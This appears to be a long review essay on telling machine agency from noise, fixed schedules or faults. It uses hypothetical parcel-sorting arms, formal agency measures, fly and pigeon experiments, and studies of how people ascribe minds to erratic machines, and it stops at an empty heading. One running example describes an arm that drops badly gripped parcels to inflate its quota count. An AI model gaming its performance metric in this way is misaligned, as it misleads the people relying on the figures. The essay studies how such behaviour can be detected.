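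Turing proposed an experiment in which a poor chess player faces either another poor player or a "paper machine", a person who works through a chess program by hand. The player may find it hard to tell which he is facing. Proudfoot reads the experiment as a test of the observer, and reads Turing's remarks as supporting only a sufficient condition for intelligence, so a machine could be intelligent without impressing anyone.

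*Agency is bugs and uncertainty*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that agency often reflects an observer's inability to explain and predict what a system does. For example, a user whose program misbehaves may feel that a hostile mind is at work, while the programmer who wrote it sees a bug.

The post distinguishes known randomness, which still allows useful predictions, from Knightian uncertainty, which allows none. It focuses on the second, and gives the example of a tornado that seems to chase someone who repeatedly fails to guess where it will go. An engineer who has measured Arm B's deviation rate can predict its failures well enough to decide how strong a net to buy. On this view, a known rate of random failure makes a machine look less like an agent.

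Several readers objected that predictable things can have agency. One pointed out that a game player with predictable moves may seem stupid but is still acting and choosing. Another had written a simulated robot that hunts for food particles. He knew exactly how it worked and that it would find the food, but was still willing to credit it with limited agency. The post's author replied that there is no absolute difference between true and apparent agency.

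If agency means pursuing a goal, the robot is a good counterexample, because it will still change course when the food moves, even after someone has read its code and stopped being surprised by it. The post is more convincing about why people attribute agency than about what a machine can do. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*. They note that people's readiness to see intentions may come from their own habits of interpretation, so a stronger claim about the system needs evidence of its capacities.

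### Interactivity, autonomy and adaptability

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, looked for a concept of agent that does not require free will or mental states. They set three conditions:

- **Interactivity:** the system responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- **Autonomy:** it can change its state without a stimulus.
- **Adaptability:** it can change the rules by which its state changes.

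Whether a system meets these conditions depends on the level of abstraction, which is the set of features an observer chooses to describe.

All four arms are interactive, since they move when a parcel arrives. An arm with an internal random generator can also meet the autonomy condition. The radium in Arm B decays whether or not parcels are on the belt, so if the detector's reading is part of the arm's state, that state changes without a stimulus. A pseudorandom generator that runs continuously on an internal clock also changes the arm's state without a stimulus. But if the generator computes a new number only when a parcel arrives, the parcel is the stimulus and the arm does not meet the condition, even if it drops exactly the same parcels as an arm that does.

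Randomness is unnecessary, because an arm with an ordinary clock inside it would meet the condition just as well. Whether the arm meets the condition also depends on the level of abstraction. If the observer treats the clock's ticks as an outside stimulus, the arm no longer counts as changing by itself.

The adaptability criterion is harder to meet. The generator changes the number Arm B uses, but the arm always lets go when that number is below the same limit. Arm D changes its own rule only if it keeps learning.

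van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, set a stricter standard of autonomy. They distinguish a system that merely keeps going without human feedback from one whose behaviour is "authentic", meaning that it goes back to what this individual system has experienced and learned. Their example is a cat that has developed a liking for pushing things off tables. Arm B's generator does not make its drops authentic in this sense, because a second arm with the same seed would drop on the same turns whatever either arm had lifted before. A learning Arm D comes closer. However, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil also require an agent's history to influence its goals, and Arm D's engineers chose its quota for it.

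### Comparing an agent with a device

Orseau and colleagues turned the physical and intentional stances into a calculation and left out the design stance. A "device", in their terms, follows a mapping from inputs to outputs. An "agent" chooses outputs that serve a goal. The calculation compares how well the two kinds of explanation predict a record of behaviour:

P(agent | record) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

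M_agent is the average probability of the recorded actions under the agent explanations, and M_device is the same average under the device explanations. The formula assumes that agent and device were equally likely at the start.

They tried this on a small simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons, in which a triangle could move in four directions. A device chose each move based on the kind of cell in front of it and its last move. With six kinds of cell and four last moves, there are 24 situations and 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, possible tables assigning a move to each situation. An agent had one of the four balloons as its goal and took a best move towards it, except for some proportion of mistakes. The calculation averaged over the goals and different mistake rates.

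The table gives some of the results. The cost is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so a lower cost means a better explanation.

| Behaviour | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
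| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

Raising e to the difference in cost gives the odds in favour of an agent. For the direct route the difference is 6.85, so the odds are about 940 to 1. For the clumsy route to the blue balloon they are about 98,000 to 1. The clumsy route is stronger evidence of a goal, even though the triangle wasted 30 steps, because it is longer and the blue balloon is hard to reach by following simple reactions. Something can therefore make frequent mistakes and still have a high probability of being an agent.

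Neither explanation fits the random walk well, although the device explanation had a probability of 0.92 and the agent explanation 0.08. A fair four-sided die would give any particular sequence of 100 moves a probability of 1/4¹⁰⁰ (138.6 as a negative natural logarithm), which is better than either explanation achieves. Each explanation can imitate a die, the device by having even odds in every situation and the agent by missing its goal most of the time. The figure of 0.92 means only that the device explanation does this slightly better.

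Some systems are borderline cases. A thermostat can be described as a device that starts heating below a set temperature or as an agent that wants the room to be near that temperature, and the two descriptions are about equally simple. The policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, only reacts to the current position, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights.

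To use the method, an observer needs a record of the machine's inputs and outputs, a list of possible goals, and a model of the environment for working out the best moves, but does not need to look inside the machine. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* notes that Orseau and colleagues tested the method only in small grids.

### Changing what actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) raised two objections to this approach in *Discovering Agents*. If a system has only a few possible behaviours, such as a single choice between two options, any description of it is already so short that mentioning a goal cannot shorten it. The comparison also covers only what the system actually does, so a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe might pass for an agent because it stops the water perfectly.

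"Discovering Agents" proposes asking what a system would do if its actions had different effects. An agent would change its policy, the rule that determines what it does given the information it has. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent by this test, because it would not behave differently if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but there is ice, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

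0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If the mouse chooses left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.30. Suppose the experimenters change the probability of cheese on the right to 0.1 and let the mouse learn this over repeated trials. The chances for left and right swap, so a mouse that wants cheese will start to choose left. The experimenters could also keep the original cheese probability and change the ice so that the mouse usually slips. The mouse should then choose left to end up on the right.

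Whether a simple machine counts as an agent depends on whether its creation counts as part of the system. If someone replaces a heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. Designers who knew about the cooler would have built the thermostat differently. Kenton and colleagues therefore conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent, but that the thermostat together with its creation process is. They treat most trained machines the same way. A machine whose policy is frozen after training will not adapt, but training in a different environment would have produced a different policy.

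This proposal requires more than a record of behaviour. The observer must be able to change what the system's actions lead to, and the system must have a chance to learn about the change. She must also choose the variables that describe the situation. To include the process that created the system, she must repeat it or know how it would have gone.

### How close a policy comes to a goal

Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, wanted to help investigators decide whether a machine that caused harm had acted towards it. They model the situation as a set of states, with probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action. From this model they calculate the highest and lowest probabilities of reaching a certain outcome that any permitted policy could achieve. The intention-quotient places the machine's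 own policy π between them:

ρ = (P_π − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

Suppose the outcome is that an arm meets its quota by noon. The worst permitted policy achieves this with probability 0.1, the best with probability 0.9, and the arm's own policy with probability 0.85. Then

ρ = (0.85 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75 / 0.8 = 0.9375

They call the denominator, 0.8, the scope of agency. It measures how much difference the machine's choices can make. If it is close to zero, even a high quotient is weak evidence. In their case study, if the scope was at least 0.5, they took a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intention and one of at most 0.25 as evidence against it. By these standards, the arm's behaviour is evidence that it intends to meet its quota.

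The case study simulated a car that hit a pedestrian at a crossing, where a parked truck blocked the view and the road was slippery. In the original sequence of events the quotient was 0.73, but the scope was only 0.18, too low to draw a conclusion. The study then varied the slipperiness, the visibility and the pedestrian's caution. Over 21 sequences, including the original, the quotient averaged 0.84 and the scope 0.50, which the study took as evidence that the car intended to hit the pedestrian. It also compared three driving policies, whose final quotients were 0.86, 0.53 and 0.14. The policy with a quotient of 0.53 was still undecided after 100 sequences.

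To use this measure, an investigator needs the machine's policy, an accurate model of the environment, a suspected goal and a set of policies for comparison. The measure does not show what the machine believes, as Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge. A car whose camera misses pedestrians could have the same policy as a car that aims at them, and therefore the same quotient.

Cano Córdoba's later thesis, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), adds that a random agent might show the same behaviour by chance. A machine that does intend an outcome may also fall short of the best policy because its training ended too early, it has to balance several goals, or it trained on an inaccurate model of its environment.

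When applied to drops, the measure can reduce to the deviation rate. If the outcome is "this parcel falls" and an arm could have held or dropped any parcel it lifted, then P_min is 0 and P_max is 1, so the quotient is the probability that the arm drops the parcel. Over 10,000 parcels, it averages 0.01 for each of Arms A, B and D.

Calculating the quotient for each parcel separately helps only a little. Arm A has a quotient of 1 on each hundredth parcel, and so does Arm D on each badly gripped parcel while the counter is on the belt. A saboteur's timer can therefore produce the highest possible score at the moment of failure. With Arm C's weak pump, a heavy parcel falls whatever the arm does, so P_min and P_max are both 1, the scope of agency is zero, and the quotient is undefined.

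### A rule that imitates Arm D

The table applies the three formal proposals to the arms. It lists two versions of Arm D, one that keeps learning from rewards and one that follows a programmer's rule: "If the grip is bad and the counter is on the belt, let go."

| Arm | Explanation favoured by the method of Orseau and colleagues | Would it adapt, as Kenton and colleagues require? | Quotient of Cano Córdoba and colleagues for "this parcel falls" |
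|---|---|---|---|
| A | Device that counts to 100 | No | 1 on every hundredth parcel, otherwise 0 |
| B | Device that lets go at random | No | 0.01 on every parcel |
| C, with a weak pump | Device that fails above 20 kg | No | Undefined for heavy parcels |
| D, learning | Agent or device, depending on the rules considered | Yes | 1 for a bad grip while a drop helps, otherwise 0 |
| D, hand-written | Agent or device, depending on the rules considered | Only together with its programmer | The same, until the engineers change something the rule leaves out |

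A simplified version of the Bayesian comparison shows why the two versions of Arm D are so hard to tell apart. Suppose the record contains ten badly gripped parcels from before the engineers moved the counter to the carts and ten from afterwards. The arm dropped the first ten and carried the others. Consider three explanations, each of which allows a 5% chance of a slip on any parcel:

- The arm tries to raise its count as fast as it can. This predicts all twenty results, so the probability of the record is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36.
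- The arm drops every badly gripped parcel. This predicts only the first ten, and the probability is 0.95¹⁰ × 0.05¹⁰, or about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴.
- The arm follows the programmer's rule, which mentions the counter. The probability is again about 0.36.

The observations support the goal over the simpler rule by 19¹⁰ (about six trillion) to 1. They don't support the goal over the programmer's rule, because both give the same prediction for every parcel. The observer can choose between those two only by how plausible she found each beforehand.

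Moving the counter does not settle the matter by Kenton and colleagues' standard either, because the programmer's rule takes the counter's position as an input, so the arm behaves differently while its policy stays the same. The engineers need to change something the rule does not account for. For example, they could return the counter to the belt and subtract two parcels from the count for every one that falls. A learning arm would gradually stop dropping parcels, while an arm with a hand-written rule would continue, although its programmer would have written a different rule if he had known about the change. The second arm therefore counts as an agent only together with its programmer, who was the one trying to make the figures look better.

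A programmer who foresaw the deduction could add another clause to the rule, and one more for each further test. Each clause would make the rule longer, and in one version of the method that Orseau and colleagues describe, every extra bit in a device's description halves its prior probability. But the programmer could instead write a general procedure that works out which action will raise the count. Its length would be fixed however many situations it covered, so the penalty would stop growing. An arm that ran this procedure would still be following a hand-written rule, but that would no longer be a reason to deny that it pursues the quota.

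### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that measuring a system's agency requires choices that the system itself does not determine. Under their four conditions, largely taken from Barandiaran and colleagues, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. Each condition requires a choice, and together these choices make up a frame of reference.

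The boundary matters for any machine with a random element. Abel and colleagues cite an example in which the boundary of a learning program may include or exclude its pseudorandom number generator. Arm B's drops come from within the arm if the arm includes its generator and seed, and from outside if the generator belongs to the environment. In the first case, the arm's quotient is 1 or 0 on any given parcel, but an observer who includes the generator without knowing the seed will put the quotient at 0.01.

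Whether a system is the source of its action depends on the variables in the causal model, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. Whether it adapts depends on what counts as a change. The programmer's version of Arm D adapts if any difference in output counts as a change, but not if its rule has to change.

Having a goal is the most troublesome criterion, because some goal can be found to fit any behaviour. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° could be said to have the goal of setting it to 20°, and a rock could be said to have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A well-known mathematical result about inferring goals from behaviour is that zero reward for every action fits any behaviour, because it makes all actions equally good. An observer therefore needs a further principle to separate meaningful goals from empty ones. Dennett's principle is usefulness, and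 others have tried simplicity.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a mathematical definition of frames, and a proof, to later work. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, but their examples show only that several frames are possible. Some frames may be better than others for a given purpose, and they leave open how to choose among them.

A change of frame also does not alter the result of an experiment. When the engineers move the counter, Arm B still drops one parcel in a hundred, wherever observers draw the boundary around its generator. Observers with different frames may disagree about whether to call Arm B an agent, but they can agree that how the drops affect its count makes no difference to whether it drops parcels.

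## Telling noise, schedules and controlled variation apart

Engineers can learn a good deal about the four arms before they take the counter off the belt or change anything else. Suppose they log 10,000 parcels for each arm, recording each parcel's weight, how well the arm gripped it and whether it fell.

### Counts and gaps

An engineer finds an unlabelled log with exactly 100 drops and wants to know whether it came from Arm A or Arm B. Arm A always produces this total. For Arm B, the probability is

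C(10,000, 100) × 0.01¹⁰⁰ × 0.99⁹⁹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.04

where C(10,000, 100) is the number of ways to choose which 100 parcels fall. The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation under one explanation divided by its probability under another, here 1/0.04, or 25. She multiplies it by the odds she would have given beforehand. If she started out thinking Arm B ten times as likely as Arm A, the odds are now 25 × 1/10, or 2.5 to 1 in favour of Arm A. That is weak evidence for so long a log.

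The gaps between drops are far more informative. Arm A's gaps are always 100 parcels. For Arm B, the probability that the next drop comes exactly k parcels after the last one is

P(k) = 0.99ᵏ⁻¹ × 0.01

These gaps have a mean of 100, the same as Arm A's, but a standard deviation of √0.99/0.01, or about 99.5. Half of them are 69 parcels or shorter, and about one in twenty is longer than 300. A gap of exactly 100 has a probability of 0.0037, so two in a row give a likelihood ratio of about 73,000 in favour of Arm A. The engineer can therefore learn more from the timing of three drops than from the total for 10,000 parcels.

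The evidence is the ratio of a pattern's probability under Arm B to its probability under a counter, and a tiny probability means little by itself. Any particular arrangement of 100 drops, evenly spaced or scattered, has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻²⁴⁴ under Arm B. Evenly spaced drops count against Arm B only because a counter makes them certain.

She also has to measure the gaps in the right units. If an arm lets go every ten minutes while the belt's speed varies, the gaps will be irregular when counted in parcels, even though they are regular in minutes.

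A good pseudorandom schedule passes all such tests, because designers of generators aim to match the statistics of independent chance. Numbers below the arm's limit turn up one time in a hundred, with the same mixture of short and long gaps that radium would give. If the engineer knows the rule but not the seed, she may still be able to find the seed. A computer can try all of the roughly 4.3 billion possible values of a 32-bit seed, and a wrong one has practically no chance of reproducing all 100 drops. A 128-bit seed has far too many possible values to try.

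Arms C and D can pass the gap test too, as long as heavy parcels and bad grips turn up in no particular order.

### Sorting the drops by circumstance

The engineer can identify Arm C by sorting the drops by weight. All 100 heavy parcels fell and none of the others did. Ten heavy parcels would have been enough, since the probability of Arm B dropping all ten is 10⁻²⁰.

She should be more careful when she doesn't know what to sort by. Suppose she sorts Arm B's drops by 20 irrelevant features, such as the colour of the tape and the day of the week, and uses a test that gives a false alarm one time in twenty. If the tests are independent, she has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. She can guard against this by using parcels from a new log to check any condition she finds.

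A real association can also mislead her. If most heavy parcels come in large boxes, size will appear to matter in Arm C's log. She could load some small boxes with lead and see whether they fall.

Sorting by grip identifies Arm D, which dropped every badly gripped parcel and no others. On this evidence, Arm D has the same kind of fault as Arm C, with a different trigger. The log contains no evidence that the quota affected the drops, because dropping a badly gripped parcel saved the arm time in every recorded case.

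### Removing the advantage

The engineers now move the counter to the carts for the next 5,000 parcels, about 50 of which the arm grips badly. Arm D drops none. Arm B would drop about 50, and its probability of dropping none is

0.99⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻²²

The likelihood ratio in favour of Arm D is therefore about 7 × 10²¹. An engineer who had thought Arm D a million times less likely than Arm B would still have odds of about 7 × 10¹⁵ to 1 in its favour. The result does not depend on Arm D being perfect. If it accidentally dropped 1% of its badly gripped parcels, the probability of it dropping none of the 50 would still be about 0.6.

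The table shows what the engineers should expect from each arm, if grip and weight are unrelated.

| Observation | Arm A | Arm B | Arm C | Arm D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops in 10,000 parcels | 100 | About 100 | About 100 | About 100 |
| Gaps between drops | Always 100 | Irregular | Irregular | Irregular |
| Drops per 100 heavy parcels | About 1 | About 1 | 100 | About 1 |
| Drops per 100 badly gripped parcels | About 1 | About 1 | About 1 | 100 |
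| Drops in 5,000 parcels with the counter on the carts | 50 | About 50 | About 50 | 0 |

Odds of this size still do not prove agency, because they compare Arm D only with Arm B. The engineers had to stop the line to move the counter, and a technician may have cleaned the suction cups while it was stopped. A repaired arm would also drop nothing, so the likelihood ratio between "it pursues its quota" and "someone repaired it" is about 1.

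The engineers can deal with the technician by repeating the change. They divide the next 5,000 parcels into ten blocks of 500, choose five blocks at random and put the counter on the carts for those five. If the drops disappear in exactly those blocks, coincidence is a poor explanation. There are 252 ways to choose five blocks out of ten, so a fault that came and went for unrelated reasons would match the choice with probability at most 1/252.

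Repeating this test will not show whether Arm D is learning or following a hand-written rule that includes the counter's position. To find out, they need to change something the rule leaves out, such as the deduction for fallen parcels.

Continued drops would not settle the matter either, because a trained arm with a frozen policy could not adapt to the counter's new place.

### Spontaneous turns in fruit flies

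Biologists face a similar problem with animals whose behaviour varies when nothing around them changes. In *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*, Maye, Hsieh and colleagues (2007) asked whether such variation is only noise. They gave the name "robot-hypothesis" to the view that a brain turns inputs into outputs by fixed rules, with some noise added.

They glued each fruit fly to a small copper hook and hung it in the middle of a lit drum, where it could beat its wings but not move forward. A meter recorded how hard the fly tried to turn left or right. Flies turn in short bursts, and the analysis concentrated on the intervals between bursts. There were three groups of 13 flies, and each fly flew for 30 minutes without a break:

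- One group saw a blank white drum that stayed still whatever the fly did.
- Another could rotate a drum with a single black stripe by trying to turn.
- The remaining group could rotate a drum with an even pattern of dashes.

The turns in the blank drum did not fit simple noise, which would have made a turn equally likely at every moment and produced intervals like Arm B's gaps. The intervals of all three groups departed further from ideal randomness than computer-generated noise did, and long intervals were too common.

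This did not rule out noise altogether, because the rate of turning might also vary at random. Arm B would behave this way if its grip weakened and recovered with the warehouse temperature. Maye and colleagues simulated turns with a randomly varying rate, and the simulations also produced too many long intervals.

They therefore examined the order of the intervals. They computed a measure of the pattern in each fly's sequence, then shuffled the intervals to see how often a shuffled sequence would give the same result. The probability was well below 5% for the flies but above 5% for the simulation with the wandering rate, so chance remained a possible explanation for the simulation's pattern.

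Shuffling destroys any kind of order, including order caused by wear. As a suction cup ages, the gaps between drops gradually shorten, and a shuffled log would lose this trend. An arm with a worn cup could therefore fail the shuffle test even though nothing controls its drops.

A forecasting test gave better evidence against noise. Maye and colleagues fitted models to part of each record and used them to predict the rest. A linear model predicts the next value as a fixed weighted sum of recent values. A nonlinear model lets the weights change with the current state. The more nonlinear the model, the better it predicted, though the improvement was slight for the intervals and much larger for the raw recordings of turning force. Maye and colleagues concluded that the flies' brains contain an "initiator", a largely deterministic mechanism so sensitive to small differences that nobody can predict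 its output exactly.

Their computer model did not behave like a fly. It consisted of three linked generators, one that started turns and two that produced left and right turns. The nonlinear pattern disappeared from its output when they adjusted it to resemble a fly, and when they made it unstable enough to show the pattern, it no longer resembled one.

A 2023 reanalysis, *Approximations of algorithmic and structural complexity validate cognitive-behavioral experimental results*, also describes the flies' behaviour as low in randomness. Algorithmic complexity is the length of the shortest program that would reproduce a record. A very short program can reproduce Arm A's log, while a log from radium almost certainly needs a program about as long as the log itself. A short program containing the rule and the seed can also reproduce a pseudorandom log, but practical methods of approximating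 algorithmic complexity will usually miss it.

The initiator would make the variation the fly's own in the sense that it comes from inside the fly and is more than accidental noise. Maye and colleagues go further and call it genuine spontaneity, or "voluntariness", which does not follow. A parcel arm could have an unstable deterministic mechanism as well. Let it start from a number x₀ between 0 and 1, compute

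xₙ₊₁ = 4xₙ(1 − xₙ)

and let go whenever xₙ is below 0.000247. For almost any starting number, it will drop about 1% of its parcels in the long run. An error in the tenth decimal place of x₀ will ruin a forecast after a few dozen parcels. The drops are not like Arm B's, since half of them come immediately after another drop, and a nonlinear model would predict the next x very well. Yet this arm has no more of a purpose in dropping parcels than Arm A has.

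Maye and colleagues suggest that the flies' unpredictable turning might help them search efficiently for things that are few and far apart, and make them harder to catch. These benefits could explain why flies evolved such a mechanism, but they don't show that a particular fly was trying to find anything. In the blank drum, no turn changed what the fly saw, so the experiment could not show whether flies turn differently when unpredictable turning helps them.

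### Rewarding pigeons for variety

Schwartz (1982), in *Failure to produce response variability with reinforcement*, ran that kind of experiment with pigeons, trying to train them to vary the order of their pecks on two keys. A bird had to peck each key four times, and it got food only if the order differed from the one on the previous trial. The birds earned food on only 36% of trials, often because they repeated a favourite order or pecked one key a fifth time, which ended the trial. Schwartz concluded that rewards could not produce variability.

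Page and Neuringer (1985) noticed that Schwartz's rule worked against varied pecking. Eight pecks on two keys can form 256 sequences, but only the 70 with four pecks on each key could earn food. A computer that pecked at random under this rule earned a reward on only 29% of trials, fewer than the pigeons. When Page and Neuringer rewarded any eight-peck sequence that differed from the last one, the pigeons earned food on more than 90% of trials. In a harder version, a sequence had to differ from each of the previous 50. Random pecking would succeed about 82% of the time, since (255/256)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.82, and the pigeons also earned food on most trials.

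Getting or missing food might itself have made the birds vary, whether or not varying earned the food. Animals often try new things when an expected reward fails to arrive. Page and Neuringer tested this with a yoked control. The computer stored the order of rewarded and unrewarded trials from a bird's sessions under the variety rule, then replayed it to the same bird regardless of what it pecked. The bird got food as often as before and at the same points in the series, but it no longer had to vary, and its pecking became much less varied.

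Psychologists measure this variability with the U value,

U = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ / log₂ n

where pᵢ is the share of trials on which the bird produced sequence i and n is the number of possible sequences, here 256. A bird that always repeats one sequence scores 0, one that uses 16 sequences equally often scores 0.5, and one that uses all 256 equally often scores 1. According to Holth (2012), in *Variability as an Operant?*, the pigeons' U values rose as the rule required a sequence to differ from more of the previous ones.

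Like the deviation rate, the U value does not measure order, so a bird that worked through all 256 sequences in a fixed cycle would also score 1. But a memorised cycle should be harder to manage with longer sequences, and Page and Neuringer found that birds earned more rewards as the sequences lengthened from four pecks to six and eight. Random pecking would have this effect. If each sequence had to differ from the previous five, random pecking would succeed 72% of the time with four pecks and 98% with eight.

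The birds could also switch between varying and repeating. In another experiment, they earned food only for the sequence left-right-right-left-left when the keys were blue, and only for varying their sequences when the keys were red. They learned both, and reversed their behaviour when Page and Neuringer swapped the colours. Ward, Kynaston and colleagues (2008), in *Discriminative Control of Variability*, again found more variety when rewards depended on it than in a yoked condition, and their birds adapted faster with each reversal of the signals.

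A yoked control would also improve the test of Arm D. Moving the counter changes what a drop earns, but it may also change how quickly the arm gets credit. The engineers could record when the arm received credit, then give it credit at those same times regardless of what it did. If the drops continued, they would depend on the rate of credit and not on what each drop earned.

### What the rewards select

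Page and Neuringer concluded that variability is an operant dimension, a feature of behaviour that its consequences can shape, like the force or rate of a response. Nergaard and Holth (2020), in *A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension*, accept that the variety rule reliably produces more variety, but they doubt that the rewards act on variety itself. In their alternative explanation, which builds on work by Machado and Barba, the rewards act only on particular sequences. A sequence that has just earned food cannot earn it again for a while, so the bird becomes less likely to produce it. Sequences that it has not used lately can earn food, and the bird becomes more likely to produce those. Because these tendencies keep changing, the bird never settles on one sequence.

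This explanation also predicts the result of the yoked control. Once the rule allows repetition, a favourite sequence can earn food again and again, and the bird falls into a habit. The result therefore barely helps to decide between the two accounts (the likelihood ratio is close to 1), even though the control changed the pigeons' behaviour.

Nergaard and Holth's main evidence is that variability behaves unlike other features that rewards shape. Animals normally learn less well when more time passes between a response and its reward, but under the variety rule, a delay between pecks helps. In an experiment by Morris, fewer than 32% of pigeons' sequences met the rule when the birds could peck freely, compared with about 75% when a two-second pause followed each peck. Alcohol disrupts animals that have learned to repeat a sequence but has little effect on those that have learned to vary.

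Neuringer explains these oddities by proposing that animals have an inborn random generator and that memory of earlier pecks interferes with it, so pauses and alcohol should not reduce the variation. Nergaard and Holth reply that this may summarise the findings but leaves it unclear why rewards sometimes produce repetition and sometimes variety. Galizio, in *Mechanisms Underlying Reinforced Behavioral Variability*, raises the further difficulty that Machado saw considerable variety in eight-peck sequences under a rule that did not require it. Variety can evidently be a by-product of learning something else.

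In *Operant Variability and Voluntary Action*, Neuringer and Jensen give two marks of a voluntary act, one of which is that rewards influence how predictable it is. By this standard, Page and Neuringer's pigeons varied their pecks voluntarily. But a program could meet the same standard by storing a number for each of the 256 sequences, raising it when the sequence earned a reward and lowering it when it didn't. The program would vary its sequences under the variety rule and fall into a habit in the yoked condition, though nothing in it would represent variety or unpredictability as a goal. The pigeons may have had such a goal, but their pecks in the two conditions do not show that they did.

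## Experiments on people who watch machines err

Most people who work beside a machine never see its log. A packer next to Arm B sees a parcel fall now and then and forms an impression of why it fell. Psychologists have studied such impressions since at least 1944, when Heider and Simmel showed people a film of moving geometric shapes and viewers described the shapes as characters with motives. In later experiments, researchers varied how predictable a machine was, or how it failed, and asked people whether it chose freely, acted on purpose or had a mind.

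### The same moves in a new order

Ebert and Wegner (2011), in *Mistaking Randomness for Free Will*, came close to comparing Arm A with Arm B. They asked people online to imagine that scientists had found life on another planet, and showed them an "alien", a small triangle that moved on a textured surface. The triangle went through a set of nine half-second actions (three moves forward, two left turns, two right turns and two rests) seven times. One kind of alien kept the same order throughout, while the other followed a newly shuffled order each time. There are 9!/(3! × 2! × 2! × 2!) = 7,560 possible orders.

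Both kinds of alien therefore made 21 moves forward, 14 left turns, 14 right turns and 14 rests in about half a minute, so any rate a viewer could have calculated was the same for both. Neither alien headed for anything in particular, because Ebert and Wegner did not want one to look more intentional than the other.

The analysis covered 271 people. Each rated the first alien they saw on ten statements about free choice, for example that it was consciously deciding how to act. On a five-point scale, the shuffled alien averaged 3.36 and the repeating alien 2.76. The two sets of ratings overlapped a good deal. If they follow bell curves, a random viewer of the shuffled alien would give a higher rating than a random viewer of the repeating one about 69% of the time.

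People also rated the shuffled alien as more thoughtful about its behaviour (3.21 against 2.70). But they did not find it clearly more intentional (3.26 against 3.04), and they rated it slightly less purposeful (2.81 against 3.01). The last two differences are small enough to be due to chance. Shuffling seems to have made the alien look freer without making it seem to be trying to achieve anything, so the rating that rose is not the one most directly relevant to agency in the minimal sense.

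Viewers did not know what produced the movements, so crediting the less predictable alien with more freedom was not necessarily a mistake. Ebert and Wegner therefore ran a second version with 91 people in the analysis. They told viewers that the aliens travelled only on flat ground, which appeared as a white path. The path covered exactly the squares the alien would visit, so viewers could see from the start everywhere it would go, and most understood the restriction. The gap hardly changed, with 3.26 for the shuffled alien and 2.67 for the repeating one.

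This control is weaker than it looks because the path showed where the alien would go, but not when it would turn, rest or double back. A viewer could accept that the ground limited where the alien could go and still believe that the alien chose what to do within those limits.

Ebert and Wegner found a similar effect in how people experience their own actions. In another experiment, 214 people followed on-screen instructions to press P or Q a hundred times. For some, the letters alternated; for others, the computer picked each one at random. Both groups nearly always pressed the key they were told to, but those with random letters felt they had chosen more freely (3.81 against 3.41). Even people who did not believe in free will showed the effect.

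Ebert and Wegner do not claim that randomness is necessary or sufficient for an impression of free choice. They add that the action has to make sense in its setting. A random turn makes sense for a wandering alien, but dropping a parcel does not make sense for a parcel arm, so a packer may well attribute Arm B's drops to a fault.

A packer may also not notice that Arm A is more regular than Arm B. The repeating alien's routine took four and a half seconds, so viewers saw all of it seven times. Arm A's routine takes a hundred parcels, and someone who isn't counting will see only that a parcel falls occasionally, as with Arm B.

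### Unpredictable gadgets

In *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) proposed that unpredictable machines seem to have minds because people want to understand, predict and control what is around them, and treating a puzzling object as a person is one way to make sense of it. Waytz and colleagues call this anthropomorphism, meaning attributing humanlike mental states to something that is not human.

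Waytz and colleagues first surveyed 49 students about ordinary computer trouble. Those whose computers went wrong more often were more inclined to agree that the computer appeared to have a mind of its own (a correlation of 0.52). In a second survey, of 63 students, the correlation between computer trouble and the appearance of beliefs and desires was 0.34. Waytz and colleagues point out that something else could explain these correlations. For example, students who know little about computers may have more trouble with them and also understand less about what happens when they fail.

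An experiment avoided this problem by giving people different descriptions of the same 30 gadgets, including Clocky, an alarm clock on wheels. Some of the 32 participants read that the owner could program Clocky either to run away or to jump on top of them when they pressed the snooze button. The others read only that it would do one or the other. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how much each gadget had a mind, intentions, emotions and similar traits. The average was 2.02 for gadgets described as unpredictable and 1.69 for those described as predictable. People also found the unpredictable versions less attractive and less efficient, so they were not simply rating them higher on everything.

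Both averages are close to 1, which meant "not at all". Most people apparently did not think that either kind of gadget had much of a mind, although Waytz and colleagues had asked them to take the questions literally. The descriptions also differed in control as well as predictability, since only the owner of the predictable Clocky could decide what it did. Arm A would be a better test of predictability alone, because a packer could learn to predict its drops without being able to prevent them.

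Waytz and colleagues repeated the comparison with 23 people in a brain scanner. The gap was wider this time (2.73 against 1.58 on a five-point scale), and questions about the unpredictable gadgets produced more activity in a frontal brain area that is active when people think about other minds. That area also responds to rewards and failed predictions, so the scans only modestly support the idea that people were really crediting the gadgets with minds.

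Waytz and colleagues checked whether people simply associate unpredictability with humans. They asked 39 other people which kind of movement was more typical of a human, and 24 chose predictable movement.

### A robot that answers at random

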